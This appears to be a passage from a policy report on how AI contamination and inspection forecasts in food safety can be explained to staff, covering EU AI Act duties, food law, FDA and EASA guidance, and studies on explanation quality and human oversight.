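Explanations in food safety may work best for import papers. The FSA already uses AI to extract information from documents such as shipping manifests, according to *Food Standards Agency* (Gwynne, 2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question. Suppose a system flags a consignment because it reads 400 boxes on the health certificate and 440 on the invoice. An officer can compare the two pages in a minute, and she will also see if the system misread a handwritten 400. The explanation lets her check the system's answer without redoing the whole task.

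Workshop participants similarly preferred a confidence score with a reason to a bare pass or fail, so that officers could spend their time on doubtful cases. One said, "You need a reason why something isn't allowed in." However, when the system passes papers, it gives officers no discrepancy to check, and another participant said that people would still need to take samples "even when it looks like it's working".

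The workshop is useful evidence of what experienced people expect, but the participants discussed scenarios and didn't measure anything. The report doesn't give the number of participants who held each view. They also disagreed about whether AI needs new standards for transparency and traceability.

### Tests on food safety officers

The published tests of these models provide little evidence about how officers would use the explanations. Sari and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their models on data and did not ask any inspectors to make decisions with the charts. The FSA pilot and the Hangzhou trial gave working officials predictions or risk scores, but neither project compared officials who saw explanations with officials who didn't. The FSA Science Council recommends that the agency commission research on how people in the food system respond to AI, and suggests borrowing from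 medicine, where such research is further along.

A council could run the comparison during ordinary work. Officers would see the forecast and the reasons for a random half of the businesses waiting for inspection, and only the forecast for the rest. They would choose which businesses in each half to visit first, and inspectors who had not seen the forecasts would rate them. The council would then compare how many of the early visits in each half found a failing business.

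The difficulty is the number of visits the trial would need. Suppose 25% of early visits find a failing business when officers see only the forecast. To reliably detect a rise to 35%, the trial would need about 330 visits in each half, which several councils could manage together. To detect a rise to 28%, it would need about 3,400 in each half. The average benefit of explanations in Haag's analysis was very small, so the trial would probably need the larger number, which only a national scheme could reach.

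## What laws and official guidance require

No EU law expressly requires a food plant or inspectorate to explain a contamination forecast to its staff. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest, but its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and most food safety models fall outside that category. Food law covers the decisions people make with these models, and some of its duties are hard to meet if nobody can explain the forecast.

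### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Under the Act, the provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it at work. If the chicken model were high-risk, the software vendor would be the provider and the plant would be the deployer.

Article 13 covers what the vendor tells the plant. The system must be transparent enough for the plant to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions that include its purpose, its accuracy in testing and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions have to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a vendor doesn't have to supply a SHAP chart. An officer deciding whether to accept a forecast would find much of what she needs in these instructions, but she would need another source to find out if that day's humidity reading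 was missing.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and disregard or override its output in any particular situation.

Under Article 26, the plant must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months. A plant that makes frozen meals with an 18-month shelf life would need to keep its logs much longer to investigate an outbreak.

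Article 86 covers people affected by a decision, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejected based on a system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give this right to the expert who made the decision.

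These rules were due to take full effect between August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. The new dates depend on whether a system is high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or because it belongs to a regulated product (Annex I).

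| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions | Deployer | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Provider | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | The overseer, and people the system could harm | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint capable overseers, monitor, keep logs | People the system could harm | Same dates |
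| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The amendment did not change Article 86, which still applies from its original date. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the right in Article 86 probably has little practical effect before then.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

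### Is a food safety model high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. A law listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, must cover the product and require an outside body to assess it.

The chicken model does not qualify as a safety component because Annex I doesn't list food law, so chicken is not a product of the relevant kind, even if a bad batch could be dangerous. The model does have a safety function. Under the amended definition, a component has one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health, and a Listeria forecast has that purpose. The amendment excludes quality control systems only if they are used solely for matters unrelated to safety.

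A camera used to remove bone fragments is a harder case if it is built into a sorting machine, because Annex I includes machinery. It would count as high-risk only if machinery law required an outside assessment of it. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Critical infrastructure includes water supply but not food supply. A model that forecasts Listeria in chicken is therefore not high-risk, although a safety component used in running a waterworks can be.

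A model that ranks food businesses for inspection is not on the list either, but a change of purpose could put a model there. If the chicken plant used its data on how people move through the room to score individual cleaners, it would be monitoring workers' performance, which is a listed use. An authority that investigates crimes might also come within the law enforcement category if it used a model to assess the risk that a particular trader would commit food fraud, which is quite different from predicting a takeaway's hygiene rating.

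The Act therefore treats the tool that ranks applicants for the cleaning crew as high-risk, but not the tool that helps decide whether the chicken ships. There is some reason for this, since food already has its own safety law, but it means that Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 don't protect the manager or her customers. The classification is unlikely to change soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission concluded in May 2026 that Annex III needed no immediate changes. It also published draft guidelines on classification that month, which may help with borderline cases such as the camera.

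The "AI literacy" duty in Article 4 does apply to the plant, whatever the risk category. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, they only have to take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The plant could probably comply with a short course that doesn't cover the chicken model's record on the new slicer.

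### What food law requires

Regulation 178/2002 applies to food whether or not anyone used a model. Article 6 bases food law on risk analysis, which combines risk assessment, risk management and communication to the public, as in the Codex principles. The assessment must be "independent, objective and transparent". Under the precautionary principle in Article 7, if an assessment identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, authorities may take provisional measures while they wait for better evidence. The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

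Sapienza (2022), in *Explanations in Risk Analysis*, argues that these rules themselves create a need for explanation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks for the Commission and has explored using machine learning to do so. If EFSA's scientists can't tell how a model reached its result, neither they nor the officials who rely on their opinion can properly scrutinise the risk. Sapienza therefore counts a model's opacity as part of the scientific uncertainty. When that uncertainty is intolerably high, officials have to take the "most cautious decision", so an unexplained model leads to stricter measures. He also recommends checking an opaque model's results against a conventional method.

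Linking caution to opacity has the advantage of giving anyone who wants a product approved a reason to use a model that people can examine. But Article 7 says that authorities "may" act, so it permits precaution without requiring the most cautious decision, and the requirement of proportionality can rule that decision out. On a production line, the most cautious decision would be to hold every batch, which in the chicken plant means holding 9,900 clean batches a year to stop 100 contaminated ones. For inspections, there may be no most cautious decision, since visiting one restaurant first means visiting another later.

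Opacity is also a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose a black-box model has made accurate forecasts for 5,000 randomly tested batches, but nobody has tested a one-page scorecard. Officials could follow every step of the scorecard and still know less about whether its forecasts are accurate. They would learn little more about the chicken from adding a SHAP chart to the black box, but much more from Sapienza's proposed cross-check.

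Articles 6 and 7 also concern lawmakers and public authorities, so they do not give a plant manager a right to an explanation from her vendor. Sapienza describes the paper as conceptual and does not specify what kind of explanation would satisfy the principle.

Article 19 of the same regulation applies more directly to the plant. A company that has reason to believe it has sold unsafe food must start to withdraw it and inform the authorities. The article sets no probability that counts as reason to believe. Suppose the model is updated overnight and now puts the risk for a batch that shipped yesterday at 12%. The manager needs to know what changed to judge whether she has to act. A new positive swab from the slicer is a much better reason to believe the batch is unsafe than a corrected typing error in the humidity log.

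Regulation 852/2004 requires food companies to have procedures for controlling hazards, to verify that these work, and to show the authorities evidence that they comply. If a plant cuts back its swabbing because of the model, an inspector can ask what justifies that. The plant could answer better with test results and records than with the reasons for any single forecast. The FSA's Science Council considers existing food law sufficient for AI.

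### Choosing whom to inspect

Regulation 2017/625, which has applied since December 2019, requires authorities to inspect food businesses regularly and according to risk. Article 9 lists what they must consider, including the type of food and activity, the location, the operator's past record, the reliability of the operator's own checks, and any information that might indicate a breach.

An inspectorate that follows a model therefore needs an accurate list of the model's inputs, for the same reason the officer with the drain repair needed one. Here, though, the law requires officers to consider any of these factors that the model leaves out.

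The restaurant owner has a weaker claim to an explanation. If an authority orders her to close or to withdraw food, Article 138 requires it to give written reasons, and she can appeal under national law. But the inspector can cite evidence such as mouse droppings without mentioning the forecast that prompted the inspection. The regulation doesn't require an authority to tell a business why it came first on the list.

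Data protection law may not help the owner either. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Sapienza considers it inapplicable to food risk analysis, which doesn't make decisions about individuals. That is right for additive approvals, but a restaurant may belong to a sole trader, whose data is personal. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A trader could make the same argument about an inspection score, but she would have to show that being inspected sooner affects her as seriously as being refused a loan, which seems unlikely.

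### Medicine: can the clinician review the basis?

American law on medical software puts more weight on whether the expert can check a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. One condition is that the maker intends the software to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if its recommendations are explained well.

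The FDA issued final guidance on this test in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. To pass, the software or its labelling should describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it requires, how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the validation results. The output should also point out relevant facts about the individual case, including missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to pass, because a clinician wouldn't have time to review the basis for its output.

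This list is better than Article 13's for checking a forecast because it includes what is missing in this case. The FDA also treats having enough time as a condition for independent review. A food plant could apply this by asking whether the manager can compare the forecast with the swab records before the truck leaves. If she can't, the plant should treat the model as making the decision and test it accordingly.

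Under the AI Act, a riskier system has to meet more requirements, including some on transparency, whereas in the United States, a reviewable recommendation can exempt the maker from device regulation altogether. This exemption assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation won't rely on it too much. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that, since heat maps that should have revealed a model's bias barely helped. The test also depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, which is easier to establish than what they do in practice.

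### Aviation: explanations at the right time

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed guidance of the three. Its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators, who need recorded data to work out what happened, from those for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need information during the task.

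A company seeking approval should identify which outputs need explaining to pilots and controllers. Each explanation should be clear and let the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. The level of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, and the timing should suit the urgency of the situation. Users should be able to ask for further explanation. The company should also ensure that the explanations are valid and that the system monitors whether its inputs are within the limits it was designed for.

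In the chicken plant, this would mean a short display for the manager to read while the truck waits, the full swab history on request, a warning when the humidity is higher than any in the training data, and a log for the investigator. These would cover most of what the manager needs in order to check a forecast, but they would help less with evidence the model doesn't use, such as the drain repair.

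The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The AI Act mostly leaves aviation to its own rules, but the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The larger difference from food is that an aviation regulator examines a safety-critical system before anyone flies with it, while a food plant can start using a forecasting model without such a review.

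### What developers do with such rules

A rule that requires clear explanations works only if software developers can produce them. Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, tested whether 124 students on a graduate course could do this. Most had worked or interned in data science or software engineering. Each had about eight hours to write explanations for a smartphone device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

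The researchers assigned each student one of six policies at random. Half of the policies were a single sentence requiring clear and accessible explanations. The others added a detailed list of requirements, including language at an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Some policies gave human–AI collaboration as their purpose, some gave the dignity of individuals, and some gave no purpose.

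Of the students, 98% produced a picture of the eye with highlighted regions, and 82% reported the model's accuracy. But the researchers judged only 2% of the explanations clear and accessible to people without technical training. Many students included no text on how to read the highlighted picture, and one printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Few told patients what the result meant for them or what to do next.

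The detailed policy didn't make the language of students' explanations any clearer, but it led more students to describe safeguards and ways to report problems, which the short policy didn't mention. Most still left these out. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the system, although the first sentence of every policy required it. The stated purpose had no significant effect on compliance. Students also judged their own work poorly, as the researchers agreed with only two of the 31 who offered evidence that their explanations were clear.

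Detailed rules may still be useful despite these results. The students had no medical training and no access to nurses. Their grades didn't depend on the differences between the policies, whereas a company facing a fine would presumably try harder. Their course had taught them mainly technical methods of explanation, and some of them compared policies with one another, which could have hidden a real effect. The researchers, not nurses or patients, judged the clarity, and they acknowledge that their expertise may have made them harsher than ordinary users.

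Still, a food software vendor could easily make the students' mistake of using familiar tools and assuming that the result would make sense to somebody else. Abba Omar and colleagues recommend combining policy with training or enforcement, and having developers test their explanations on an end user. An inspectorate can write such a test into a contract so that the vendor can't simply declare the display clear. For example, it can require that eight of ten officers who have never seen the display find the missing reading within a minute.

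Lawyers also have trouble with the standard explanation tools. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed specialists in law and AI several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP charts. Based on nine questionnaires and six interviews, they report that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information, and they couldn't say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The group was very small, but a vendor who claims that SHAP makes a product "compliant" should still have to specify which legal requirements it meets.

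### A duty to oversee and the means to do it

Even where Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply, they may not change much for the person using the system. Article 14 requires that the system enable her to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is only a modest protection when people follow wrong forecasts for reasons such as time pressure, blame and habit. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They also argue that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects causes in the setting where people use the system. A vendor that puts a warning on the display still can't stop the plant from giving the manager 40 batches an hour.

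Article 26 addresses the plant, and the word "support" could be read to include time. If a manager spends ten minutes at the slicer for each of the 585 flagged batches, she needs about two hours a week. Doing the same for the 9,415 unflagged batches would take 1,569 hours a year, close to a full-time job. The Act doesn't specify whether effective oversight means checking only the flagged batches or the unflagged ones too. A plant that named her as the overseer without reducing her other duties might have the right paperwork but no oversight of the unflagged batches.

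Overseers need evidence as much as they need time. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had information of their own. Without it, an overseer with full authority to override a model can only guess when to do so. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking.

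The officer can also have formal authority to override a forecast but not be free to use it, for example if each override requires a phone call to a supervisor. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides. This is sensible if the log includes results, as the chicken plant's does. To test whether oversight is real, a regulator could also ask the plant to run a drill with a planted fault and see whether the manager notices it, has time to check, and can hold the batch without asking anyone.
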